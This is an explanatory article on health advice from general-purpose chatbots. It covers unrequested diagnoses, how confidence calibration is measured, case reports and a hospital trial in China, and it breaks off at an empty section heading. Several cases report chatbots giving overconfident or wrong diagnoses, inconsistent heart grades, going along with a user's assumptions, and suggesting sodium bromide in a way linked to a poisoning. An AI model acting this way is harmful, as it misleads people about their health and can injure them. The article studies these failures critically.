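# Medical advice from general-purpose chatbots: unrequested diagnoses and confident errors

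## Unrequested medical claims and how confidence is measured

General-purpose chatbots are AI products that answer questions on any subject. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to generate more text. None of the three began as a medical tool, but people ask them health questions, and the answers range from textbook explanations to diagnoses of the user.

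Two recurring complaints are that chatbots sometimes give users diagnoses they didn't ask for and sometimes sound more certain than the evidence allows. These are separate problems, because whether a user asked for a claim doesn't determine whether it is right. Each case therefore raises three questions: whether the user asked for the claim, whether it was right, and whether the chatbot's confidence matched the evidence.

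### Information, diagnosis and triage

Suppose a user types, "For two weeks I've had a burning feeling behind my breastbone after meals." A chatbot could reply with health information, which is about people in general. For example, it could say that stomach acid rising into the gullet often causes this feeling, that coffee and fatty food can bring it on, and that heart trouble occasionally feels much the same. It could instead make a diagnostic claim, which is a statement that this particular person has, probably has or does not have a condition. "You have acid reflux" and "It isn't your heart" are both diagnostic claims, and the second is potentially more dangerous. Or it could give triage advice, which is about how urgently the person needs care, such as "See a doctor this week, and call an ambulance if the pain spreads to your arm or jaw." Under-triage is advice that understates the urgency,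 such as telling someone who needs hospital care to rest at home, and over-triage is advice that overstates it.

Real answers mix all of these, and adding one pronoun can turn information into a diagnosis, as when "reflux often feels worse at night" becomes "your reflux often feels worse at night". DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argue that chatbots blur the line between summarizing information and making a judgement about someone's care. Interpreting symptoms, or advising whether they merit a doctor's attention, has long been treated as medical guidance. Yet chatbots do this without the licensing, malpractice liability and device regulation that apply to a clinician's work.

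### Three degrees of "unrequested"

The message about the burning feeling contains no question, so it is hard to say which reply the user wanted. Other, clearer messages show that a medical claim can be unrequested to three different degrees.

A medical claim is unrequested in the first degree when the user asked about something other than health. For example, a user asks for help with an email to a manager about a missed deadline and mentions a month of bad sleep. The chatbot writes the email and adds that the user is showing signs of depression.

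In the second case, the user asks about health but not for a diagnosis. For example, a user asks which antacids are safe to take with ibuprofen, and the chatbot's reply includes a claim that the user has an ulcer.

In the third case, the user did ask for a diagnosis but got one that was firmer or wider than the facts support. Asked what causes the burning, the chatbot is too firm if it declares reflux when the description fits several conditions, and too wide if it adds a hernia and an anxiety disorder that nothing in the message pointed to. The complaint about unrequested claims overlaps here with the complaint about confidence, because the user did not request the part of the diagnosis that goes beyond the facts.

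The closest published distinction is between "incidental exposure", where people come across health information without looking for it, and "active seeking" (DeVerna and colleagues). Their example of incidental exposure is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, whose public replies reach users who never asked it anything. They class chatbot conversations as active seeking, so someone who asks a chatbot only for an email and gets an unrequested medical claim doesn't clearly fit either category.

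Volunteering a medical claim is not wrong in itself. Doctors do it too, and patients are often glad they did. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes how Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco, used ChatGPT when her mother in Indonesia suddenly lost vision and the family blamed fatigue. Santoso entered the symptoms and the advice given so far. ChatGPT warned of a hypertensive crisis (dangerously high blood pressure) and a possible stroke. A blood pressure reading confirmed the concern, and her mother went to hospital. OpenAI chose this story for a health policy document, so it doesn't show how often such warnings are right. It does show that a rule against unrequested claims might leave an emergency unrecognized.

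### How many people ask, and with what products

More than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT health and wellness questions, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 18 June. The company had given the same figure in January, and by late July it was reporting more than 300 million. These totals include people who want help with insurance or with building healthier habits, and who may never mention a symptom.

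Data from outside OpenAI also suggest that health is a major use of ChatGPT. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026 that 65,689 American adults chose to share. Health and medicine was the main subject of 10.2% of them, more than any of the other 27 subjects, and 49% of participants had at least one conversation with health as a main or secondary subject. OpenAI reported in January that healthcare accounts for more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide. The two percentages are hard to compare directly because the Rutgers figure is a share of conversations in the United States, while OpenAI's is a share of messages worldwide.

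Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June for the Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. About a third (34%) use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, which is a request for a diagnosis, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor, which is a request for triage. Another 22% want to learn more about a diagnosis a doctor has already made, and 20% want help with lab results. All but 5% of these users find the answers at least somewhat helpful, but users can find an answer helpful even when it is inaccurate. DeVerna and colleagues point out that someone wrongly reassured by a chatbot may never connect a late diagnosis with the conversation that delayed it.

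The companies built products around this demand in 2026. On 7 January OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and wellness apps. It opened to a small group from a waitlist. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Four days later Anthropic followed with its own health features, according to Kahn's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features* (2026). US subscribers to Claude's Pro and Max plans could link their lab results and health records, and get summaries of their medical history, plain-language explanations of test results and help preparing for appointments.

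OpenAI released its product more widely on 23 July 2026, as Health in ChatGPT, to American users aged 18 and over on the web and on Apple's mobile devices. By then outside researchers had tested the January version's triage, with disputed results. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reported that OpenAI's executives repeated at the July launch that ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment. Yet a quarter of American adults use chatbots to find out what their symptoms mean. In November OpenAI said it would extend the feature to Mac computers and Android phones, though Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) found no release date.

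The January version kept health data out of ordinary conversations, but more than 70% of early testers' health conversations took place outside the dedicated space, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The July version can therefore use connected medications, lab results and recent visits in any conversation. It asks permission each time unless the user has turned the prompts off. OpenAI's examples are benign, such as remembering a dietary restriction when suggesting a restaurant. But the design also gives the chatbot more material for unrequested medical remarks in conversations about other subjects.

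### Calibration

Researchers need to measure a chatbot's confidence before they can judge whether it is overconfident. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares several measures: a number the model states, the words it chooses ("probably", "almost certainly"), the probabilities it computes internally as it answers, and the agreement among its answers when the same question is repeated many times. An ordinary user sees only the words and, rarely, a number. This stated confidence changes with the phrasing of the prompt, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes. It also does not show separately whether the model has some internal signal of uncertainty and whether its words convey that signal accurately.

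Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the claims made at that confidence are right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) puts the test simply: when a model gives 40% confidence, is it correct 40% of the time? The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the claims into bins by stated confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of claims that were right, and average the gaps, giving each bin weight in proportion to its number of claims:

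ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of claims in bin b, N is the total number of claims, acc_b is the share of claims in the bin that were right, and conf_b is the bin's average confidence. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

A hypothetical chatbot makes 100 diagnostic claims, 60 at 90% confidence and 40 at 60% confidence. Of the claims made at 90% confidence, 42 (70%) are correct, and of those made at 60% confidence, 24 (60%) are correct.

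| Stated confidence | Claims | Right | Share right | Gap | Weight | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The expected calibration error is 0.12, and all of it comes from the claims made with 90% confidence. This chatbot is overconfident in the claims it sounds most certain about, which are also the ones a patient is most likely to act on.

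The figure depends somewhat on how the bins are drawn. For this reason, *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which tested models on specialist examination questions and invented patient cases, warns that its ten-bin estimates are descriptive. Several of the models often gave probabilities exactly on the edge between two bins. A claim at 90% may then be grouped with claims at 85% or with claims at 95%, depending on which bin includes the edge.

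A low calibration error also doesn't mean that a chatbot's confidence separates right claims from wrong ones, which matters a great deal to a patient. Suppose the developer of the chatbot above makes it say 70% wherever it used to say 90%. The calibration error drops to zero, but the 18 wrong claims in that group still carry the same label as the 42 right ones, so a person reading "70%" can't tell which kind they have received. In the extreme case, a chatbot could attach 66% to all 100 of its claims, 66 of which are right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that constant confidence of this kind has a calibration error of zero but doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones at all.

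Researchers measure that second ability, discrimination, with a statistic called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right claim carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The chatbot in the table scores about 0.55, barely better than chance, both before and after the repair. A model can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. Adding the same amount to every confidence leaves a model's AUROC unchanged but destroys its calibration, so neither measure can replace the other.

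Wang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on mathematics problems with a reward that penalized the squared gap between its confidence and the outcome. Calibration error fell, but AUROC did not rise. The model had only shifted its answers among a few confidence values until its average confidence matched its accuracy. On a harder set of problems its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Even before this training, the three open models they examined gave confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and wrong answers also came with high confidence. Adding a training stage with examples spread across the whole range of confidence improved both calibration error and AUROC. These were small models doing mathematics and general reasoning, so the numbers should not be applied to medicine, but the mechanism is not specific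 to mathematics.

Confidence can also be hard to evaluate when a model is very accurate. In the rheumatology tests, two of OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, made too few errors on one set of questions to judge whether their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Base rates and false alarms

Calibration concerns all of a chatbot's claims together. For a single condition, medicine has an older vocabulary, which applies to a chatbot as it does to a blood test. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test identifies as having it. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly clears. The base rate is how common the condition is among the people being judged, before any evidence about one of them. Together these give the share of positive claims that are true:

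share true = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the number of people who have the condition and are told they have it. The denominator is that number plus the false alarms, the people who are told they have the condition but don't.

The share of a chatbot's diagnoses that are correct depends partly on how common the illness is among its users. If a chatbot has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for an illness that 1% of its 1,000 users have, it correctly diagnoses nine of the ten who are ill and wrongly diagnoses 99 of the 990 who are well. Nine of those 108 diagnoses, about 8%, are correct. If 20% of the users are ill, a chatbot with the same sensitivity and specificity makes 180 correct diagnoses and 80 false ones, so 69% are correct.

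Whether the user asked matters because people who describe symptoms and want to know the cause are, on the whole, more likely to be ill than people who want help with an email. A chatbot that volunteers diagnoses to the second group is in effect screening the general public, and at the same sensitivity and specificity, a larger share of its diagnoses will be false. A telling detail in the message can raise the odds of illness, and a doctor who speaks up unasked relies on such details. The chatbot's confidence should reflect these odds. At a base rate of 1%, a calibrated chatbot would give this diagnosis a probability of about 8%. A chatbot that gave it 90% because it detects 90% of sick people would be off by 82 percentage points.

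The base rate among people who write such messages is the hardest of these quantities to obtain, because only the company that runs a chatbot can see its conversations. Outside researchers often use vignettes instead, which are written descriptions of invented patients, and choose how many of those patients are ill. A vignette study can estimate sensitivity and specificity, but the share of true claims it finds depends on its mix of patients and may be far from the share ordinary users get.

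## Four people who were told something about their health

Researchers who use vignettes know exactly what is wrong with each patient, but nobody acts on the advice. Real cases show what people asked, what the chatbot answered and what those people did next. But the evidence is weaker in that the conversation is usually private, and the only record is often one person's account.

### The pregnancy claim

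Amanda Caswell, AI editor of the technology site Tom's Guide, had irregular periods, night sweats, mood swings and exhaustion. In the site's article *ChatGPT told me I was pregnant. It was dead wrong*, she describes listing these symptoms for ChatGPT because she wanted relief. ChatGPT congratulated her and told her she was "likely" in her first trimester. She was actually in perimenopause, the years of hormonal change before periods stop for good, and her husband had had a vasectomy.

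It is not entirely clear whether she asked for a diagnosis. If she only wanted help with her symptoms, the claim was unrequested in the second degree, because she had asked about health but not about what was wrong with her. But later in the article she mentions asking whether hormonal shifts could explain the symptoms, which is a question about causes, and pregnancy is one possible answer. On this reading, ChatGPT's fault was giving a firmer answer than the facts supported, which is the third degree.

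The wording is also inconsistent about confidence. "Likely" is a hedge, and one wrong claim made with that word doesn't prove overconfidence, but congratulating her implied that the pregnancy was certain. The symptoms didn't justify that. Irregular periods are a good reason to take a pregnancy test, but together with night sweats they are also typical of perimenopause. Asking about her age and contraception would have helped a lot in telling the two apart.

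Caswell suggests that the error came from the frequent mention of pregnancy in text about these symptoms, and from sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to go along with a user's assumptions. Sycophancy fits the facts badly, because her own suggestion of a hormonal shift was right, so a chatbot that simply agreed with her would have come closer to the truth.

Tom's Guide blamed ChatGPT Health in another headline for the article, but Caswell's text suggests that she used ordinary ChatGPT, in mid-July 2026. She writes that ChatGPT Health launched on "Thursday", which matches the wide release on 23 July, and that a Florida pastor had sued OpenAI the same week over advice he says nearly killed him. Bonk (2026), in *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT health advice that almost killed a pastor*, reported that lawsuit on 22 July. Caswell says her conversation took place in the week before the article, which puts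 it before the release. She could have had the earlier waitlist version, but she mentions neither a waitlist nor connected records.

The case is weak evidence. Caswell quotes one line of the reply in her text and doesn't give the wording of her prompt, though much of the case depends on it. She also reports no pregnancy test or doctor's opinion, although the vasectomy makes her conclusion very probable.

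### The heart grade

Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, used the waitlist version of ChatGPT Health. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted his column as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, and KFF Health News' *Viewpoints* dates the original to 26 January 2026. Fowler connected ten years of data from his watch, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. When he asked for recommendations and red flags, ChatGPT advised him to talk to his doctor about a rise in his resting heart rate and praised his sleep and activity. He then asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and ChatGPT gave him an F.

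Fowler's doctor rejected the grade. He said Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that insurance probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to disprove the grade. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute, called the assessment "baseless". When Fowler objected to the F, ChatGPT described its grades as a blunt readout of his watch data alone and offered a more useful score if he added his medical records. After he added them, the grade rose to a D.

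The low marks were based largely on two weak measurements. One was VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise. Measuring it properly requires a treadmill and a mask, but the watch only estimates it. Independent researchers have found that Apple's estimates can be too low, by 13% on average. The other was heart-rate variability, which Topol considered too imprecise to be the main basis for a judgement. Fowler also noticed that his recorded resting heart rate jumped whenever he bought a new watch, so part of the trend over the decade may have come from the devices. By the time ChatGPT gave the D, it also had his weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, but it still relied on the watch data.

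Fowler had asked for a judgement, but ChatGPT gave it with too much certainty. The evidence for this doesn't depend on his doctor being right. When Fowler repeated the question, the grade varied between F and B, which suggests that ChatGPT had little basis for any particular grade. Yet each reply gave a single letter, so someone who asked only once would not have seen the variation. ChatGPT also lost track of his age, his sex and some recent vital signs between conversations, and it sometimes left his blood tests out of the analysis.

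Claude gave Fowler a C. It also relied on the VO2 max estimate, which it graded D+, and when he repeated the question its answers ranged from C to B-. That range is narrower than ChatGPT's, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Fowler's doctor responded to the question about his heart by ordering another blood test. It included lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease that neither chatbot had suggested checking.

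OpenAI told Fowler that it couldn't reproduce the wide swings, that ChatGPT might weigh data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next, and that it was working on more stable answers. Anthropic said that variation is inherent in chatbots. Both companies said their products don't provide clinical assessments. But both chatbots declined to estimate the age at which Fowler would die, and they could have declined to grade his heart on the same grounds.

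Fowler's case is much better documented than Caswell's. He quoted several of his prompts, had two doctors look at the output and printed the companies' replies. He didn't say how many times he repeated the question or how often each grade came up, so the column doesn't show which grade was typical. "Heart health" also has no agreed scale from A to F. His doctor's estimate of heart attack risk is the nearest thing to a correct answer, and it makes an F very hard to defend, but it can't show whether he deserved a B or an A.

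### Bromide in place of table salt

In the next case the harm is certain, but nobody has produced the conversation with the chatbot. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, 5 August 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no medical or psychiatric history who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbor was poisoning him.

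The man's chloride reading was 126 millimoles per liter, above the normal range of 98 to 108. But his sodium was normal, and the balance of charged particles in his blood made no sense if that reading was correct. High levels of bromide, a chemical relative of chloride, can register as chloride in the laboratory's test. After consulting poison control specialists, the doctors decided that bromism, or bromide poisoning, was the most likely cause. Within a day of admission the man was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. A dedicated test later measured his bromide at 1,700 milligrams per liter, more than 230 times the upper limit of the reference range of 0.9 to 7.3.

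As he improved over three weeks in hospital, he explained what had happened. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, but could find advice only on cutting down the sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself by eliminating the chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

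Eichenberger and colleagues had no access to his conversation with ChatGPT, so they couldn't check what it told him. They inferred only from the timing that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. According to their report, he had read in the conversation that chloride can be swapped for bromide, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, its answer included bromide. ChatGPT said that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. Futurism reported that when the news site 404 Media tried a similar question, ChatGPT also suggested sodium bromide without a warning, although it did ask for more context.

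These tests make the man's account plausible, but they don't show what kind of error ChatGPT made. Bromide can replace chloride in many chemical compounds, but it is dangerous as a substitute in food. If the man said he wanted something to eat, ChatGPT gave him a harmful recommendation. If he asked only about chemistry, it gave a correct answer but left out the warning or follow-up question that might have stopped him. Either way, he had asked for a substitute, so the recommendation was requested. Without the exact wording of the reply, we can't judge how confident it sounded.

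According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, OpenAI first responded by pointing to its terms, which say its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* later reported that a company spokesperson also said at the time that its safety teams were working to reduce the risks and to train its products to send people to professionals.

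The error may have become rarer since. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth reported on 14 October 2026 that he had asked four chatbots the man's question, along with five common health questions. None repeated the bromide error. Illingworth thought the answers were good and the remaining problem was what they left out, which a reader can't easily notice. Because the original conversation is missing, the man's question had to be reconstructed. The case had also been widely reported for more than a year, so good answers about bromide are weak evidence of how chatbots handle a dangerous substitution that has never been in the news.

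### A warning that was right

Correct warnings also make news, but they are hard to confirm. ZME Science's *A woman asked ChatGPT for a palm reading* describes the most clearly unrequested example, in which a woman named Trinity had not asked about her health at all. ChatGPT told her fortune, but also told her to have a mole checked because it looked like acral lentiginous melanoma, a skin cancer that is easy to miss. She had noticed the mole in 2020 and never thought it dangerous. Her video about the warning had more than 4.4 million views while she was still waiting to see a dermatologist, so the article doesn't establish whether ChatGPT was right.

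Natallia Tarrien was eight months pregnant when she asked ChatGPT about a tight feeling in her jaw. It went beyond her question and suggested that she check her blood pressure. The reading was 142/109 and kept rising, and ChatGPT told her to call an ambulance. By the time she reached hospital, her blood pressure was 200/146, according to Majic 105.7's *Chat GPT Saves Pregnant Woman's Life By Advising "Call An Ambulance. Now"* (2025). Doctors diagnosed pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood pressure disorder of pregnancy, and decided to induce labor. NDTV's *US Woman Says ChatGPT Saved Her Life After Spotting Dangerous Symptoms* (2025) makes clear that the story comes from her own Instagram account, not from her doctors.

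The case with the best clinical confirmation comes from Japan. *Overcoming Normalcy Bias in Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Ikeda, Oyamada and Hayashi, 2026) describes a man in his early sixties with high blood pressure and kidney disease. At about 11:40 one morning in August 2025, he developed discomfort in his chest and neck, pain in his lower molars and a cold sweat. He thought the cause was his teeth or fatigue. He hesitated because his pulse and blood pressure seemed normal to him and the nearby heart clinics were closed that day. He typed his symptoms into a chatbot, which told him to contact emergency services immediately. He repeated the query twice and got the same instruction.

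His family called at 11:51, and he reached hospital at 12:16. An electrocardiogram showed a heart attack, and imaging found a 99% narrowing in one of the arteries that supply the heart. Doctors opened the artery with a stent 115 minutes after the symptoms began, and he recovered without complications.

The advice in this case was only partly unrequested. The man entered a list of symptoms, apparently without a question, so the case is closer to a message about burning behind the breastbone than to a palm reading. The chatbot gave him triage advice without listing possible diagnoses. Ikeda and colleagues argue that the plain command made the difference, because a list of possibilities would have allowed him to keep believing he had toothache. They don't name the chatbot or reproduce its reply, and the man might have called for help a little later anyway. But the symptoms, the times and the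 blocked artery are all on record, so this case is better documented than the others.

The firm tone suited the evidence here. Chest discomfort and a cold sweat in a man of that age justify an ambulance even if the cause turns out to be harmless, so a chatbot can be firm about the urgency while leaving the diagnosis open. Spencer Hart, an editor at the technology magazine Stuff, got an answer that separated the two. After two weeks of what he took for flu, he asked ChatGPT what was going on. It replied that it couldn't tell him exactly what was wrong, but that the pattern fitted an infection that wasn't clearing and he shouldn't wait any longer with a persistent fever and shortness of breath. His doctor prescribed antibiotics the same day for a bacterial infection.

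Hart's article in Stuff, *An AI chatbot saved my life*, also describes an answer from Gemini that he calls dangerously wrong. He had asked whether antibiotics come as small tablets, and Gemini volunteered that doxycycline, one alternative, dissolves in water to make a drink. The leaflet that came with his own doxycycline didn't mention this. However, some manufacturers do make a dispersible doxycycline tablet, so Gemini may have described a real product without making clear that ordinary capsules are different.

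### What single cases can establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. The heart attack report shows that a chatbot can help in an emergency, and Fowler's column shows that a chatbot with a person's medical data can judge it inconsistently. A case can also suggest a mechanism for others to test, such as a chatbot giving too much weight to a watch's estimate or a person applying a chemistry answer to their food.

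A single case can't show that a chatbot can tell sick people from healthy ones. A chatbot that sent every user with toothache to hospital would also have caught the heart attack in Japan. It would have perfect sensitivity for such cases and almost no specificity, but the case report would be the same. Ikeda and colleagues suggest that over-triage may be a useful safety net when missing an illness is so dangerous. That could be true of heart attacks, but it depends on how many people go to hospital unnecessarily, and the report doesn't include them.

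Cases also don't show how often anything happens, and almost every story has an opposite one. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* describes a 63-year-old man with repeated episodes of double vision days after a heart procedure. He already suspected a stroke and hoped ChatGPT would offer a milder explanation. Its reassurance delayed the diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that can precede a full stroke. The doctor who performed the procedure had also called the symptoms harmless, which makes it hard to assign blame. In the week of Fowler's column, Amy Gleason, an adviser at the US agency that runs Medicare, publicly described her daughter's experience of using ChatGPT Health for a rare disease. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) called the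 two accounts polar opposites on accuracy.

The stories that reach the public are also a selected group, because routine exchanges, such as a sensible answer about a cold, are rarely written up. OpenAI publishes successes, such as *When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT*, about a woman who credits the chatbot with leading her to a diagnosis of thyroid cancer. Journalists and lawyers look for failures.

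More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, so even very rare events produce many stories. If one in a million of them got a dangerous answer, that would be about 230 people a week, and one in a thousand would be about 230,000. Either rate could produce many times more failures than are described here, and the same reasoning applies to the rescues. To tell the two rates apart, researchers would need to sample conversations without knowing how they ended.

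## A hospital trial in China: who raises drugs and tests

A trial at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, came close to such a sample. For a month in the summer of 2025, some patients could describe their symptoms to a chatbot before seeing a doctor, and the system logged every message regardless of how the visit turned out. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used these logs in *Directional AI Advice* to measure how often the chatbot brought up drugs and tests. They had chosen at random which patients to offer the chatbot, so they could also measure how it changed patients' care.

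### Two rounds of random assignment

The hospital handles about 900 outpatient visits a day, at roughly nine minutes each. Patients book directly with specialists and have no family doctor to advise them first. The average patient in the trial was 45, and 44% were farmers. The chatbot came from a startup that had adapted a widely used general-purpose language model for health conversations. Its start screen offered symptom assessment, medication guidance and general health information, with a warning that none of this replaced professional advice.

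The researchers first randomized the 179 doctors, placing 117 in an "exposed" group and 62 in an "unexposed" group. Whenever a patient then booked online with an exposed doctor, the system had an even chance of sending the patient a link to the chatbot, on average about a day before the visit. The exposed doctors completed 11,666 visits, 5,828 with patients who had the link and 5,838 with patients who didn't. Patients of the unexposed doctors, who made another 6,010 visits, never got a link.

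Choosing patients at random lets the researchers compare people who saw the same doctor, so differences between doctors can't explain the result. But a doctor who met several chatbot users in a morning might start prescribing less to everyone, which would shrink the gap between the two groups of patients. Patients without the chatbot received much the same care from exposed and unexposed doctors, so the doctors don't seem to have changed their general habits.

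Patients used the chatbot before only 998 of the 5,828 visits for which they had a link, or 17.1%.

The researchers registered the trial in May 2025, before it began. The public entry, *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (Chen, 2025), lists prescriptions and the use of diagnostic tools among the main outcomes, so the team didn't pick them after seeing the data. Visit length is also listed, but the paper gives no result for it. The researchers planned for two weeks and 210 doctors, but the trial ran longer and included fewer doctors. The entry doesn't mention the content of the conversations or predict whether prescriptions and tests would rise or fall. The researchers' explanation of the effects on care is therefore more open to hindsight than the effects themselves.

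### What patients wrote and what the chatbot added

The conversation analysis covers 1,192 exchanges, each consisting of one patient message and the chatbot's reply, from 956 visits. More than 80% of the conversations ended after a single exchange. The researchers searched the messages and replies for keywords on four topics. For every topic in a reply, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify whether the chatbot had recommended the drug or test and, separately, whether it had added a caution. A reply could do both, for example by suggesting acetaminophen for a high fever while warning against taking strong cough suppressants without a doctor.

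| Topic | Chatbot mentions it | Patient mentions it | Caution only | Recommends with caution | Recommends, no caution | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medication | 58.9% | 11.4% | 25.5% | 44.2% | 19.1% | 11.3% |
| Antibiotics | 18.2% | 0.1% | 74.2% | 13.4% | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 11.0% | 0.8% | 87.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Diagnostic testing | 58.2% | 8.5% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 94.5% | 2.2% |

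The first two columns are shares of all exchanges, and the other four are shares of the chatbot's mentions of that topic. The chatbot mentioned general medication in 58.9% of exchanges and patients did in 11.4%, so even if the chatbot also mentioned it every time a patient did, it must have raised the subject on its own in at least 47.5% of exchanges. For testing, the minimum is 49.7%.

Some of this gap comes from length. The sample messages are only a sentence or two long, while the chatbot could write long, structured replies that touch on more subjects. A patient can also request treatment advice without mentioning a drug, for example by asking how to manage a condition, and a good answer may well name a medicine.

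When the chatbot did raise these subjects, it attached a caution to 69.7% of its mentions of general medication and to around 90% of its mentions of antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine. But in 94.5% of its mentions of tests, it recommended them without caution. Chen and colleagues call this advice "directional", meaning that it steers patients away from medication and toward testing.

That description is accurate for antibiotics and traditional medicine, which the chatbot rarely recommended, but it is too strong for general medication. The chatbot recommended a drug in 63% of those mentions (the sum of the two "recommends" columns), usually with a warning. A patient who reads that loratadine relieves itching but can cause drowsiness has received both a recommendation and a caution, and may not want fewer drugs as a result.

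The coding rules also widen the contrast between drugs and tests. Listing tests and their purposes counted as recommending them, as did conditional advice, such as going to hospital for a blood count if a fever lasted beyond the third day. Telling patients to ask a doctor whether they needed a drug did not count as recommending one. A blood count also has fewer side effects to warn about than most drugs. The 94.5% rate of uncautioned test recommendations therefore doesn't measure how sure the chatbot was that patients needed tests.

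### From the conversation to the consulting room

Care changed in the same direction as the advice. Patients with the link were 4.6 percentage points less likely to leave with a prescription, compared with an average of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a diagnostic test, compared with an average of 23%. Prescriptions for antibiotics and traditional medicine also fell, but by less.

| Outcome of the visit | Average | Effect of offering the chatbot | Estimated effect of using it |
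|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 points | −13 points |
| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 points | −9 points |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16 points |
| Return visit within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 points | −7 points |

The fall in return visits is the least certain of these results. It is only marginally significant, and it is no longer even that when the researchers allow for similarities among visits to the same doctor. The results for prescriptions and tests remain significant after that adjustment.

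The last column answers a different question from the one before it. Most people who got the link never opened it, so the effect of the offer averages a few users with many non-users. If the link did nothing for people who ignored it, then:

effect of the offer = share who used it × effect on users

effect on users = effect of the offer / share who used it

For prescriptions this gives −4.6 / 0.17, or about −27 points, and for tests 2.7 / 0.17, or about 16 points. Dividing by such a small share also multiplies the uncertainty. Based on the reported standard errors, the 95% intervals are about −34 to −19 points for prescriptions and about 7 to 25 points for tests.

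These estimates apply to people who use a hospital's chatbot when offered it, who are not typical patients. The chance of use fell by about six percentage points with each extra decade of age, and men, employed people and first-time visitors were more likely to try it. The 83% who did not use the chatbot might have reacted differently if persuaded to use it. The estimates are even less informative about people who consult ChatGPT at home with no appointment booked.

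A drop of 27 points is also surprisingly large for a tool to which most users sent only one message. One possible reason is that the offer affected some patients who didn't use the tool. The hospital sent a separate message encouraging patients to use it, and a few who ignored the link may have looked up their symptoms elsewhere. If that lowered prescriptions among non-users by one point, the estimate for users would shrink from 27 to about 22, because 27 is the result of attributing the whole change to users. The estimates for the offer itself, 4.6 and 2.7, don't depend on the assumption that only users were affected, so they are safer to quote.

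The short chatbot conversation most likely influenced doctors through their patients. Among users who answered a survey, 80.6% said they had told their doctor about the chatbot. The offer also had larger effects among doctors who described patients' outside knowledge as very helpful, raising testing by about nine points and lowering prescriptions by about ten. Among the other doctors, testing hardly changed, though prescriptions still fell by 3.5 points. Chen and colleagues can't rule out that doctors facing a less deferential patient order tests to protect themselves against a dispute. But that explanation fits poorly with an increase concentrated among the doctors most open to patients' views.

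The effect on doctors ended with the trial, but part of the effect on patients may have lasted. From October to December 2025, visits by people who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test, though this difference was only marginally significant. The difference in prescriptions had disappeared.

### Less willing to follow the doctor's advice

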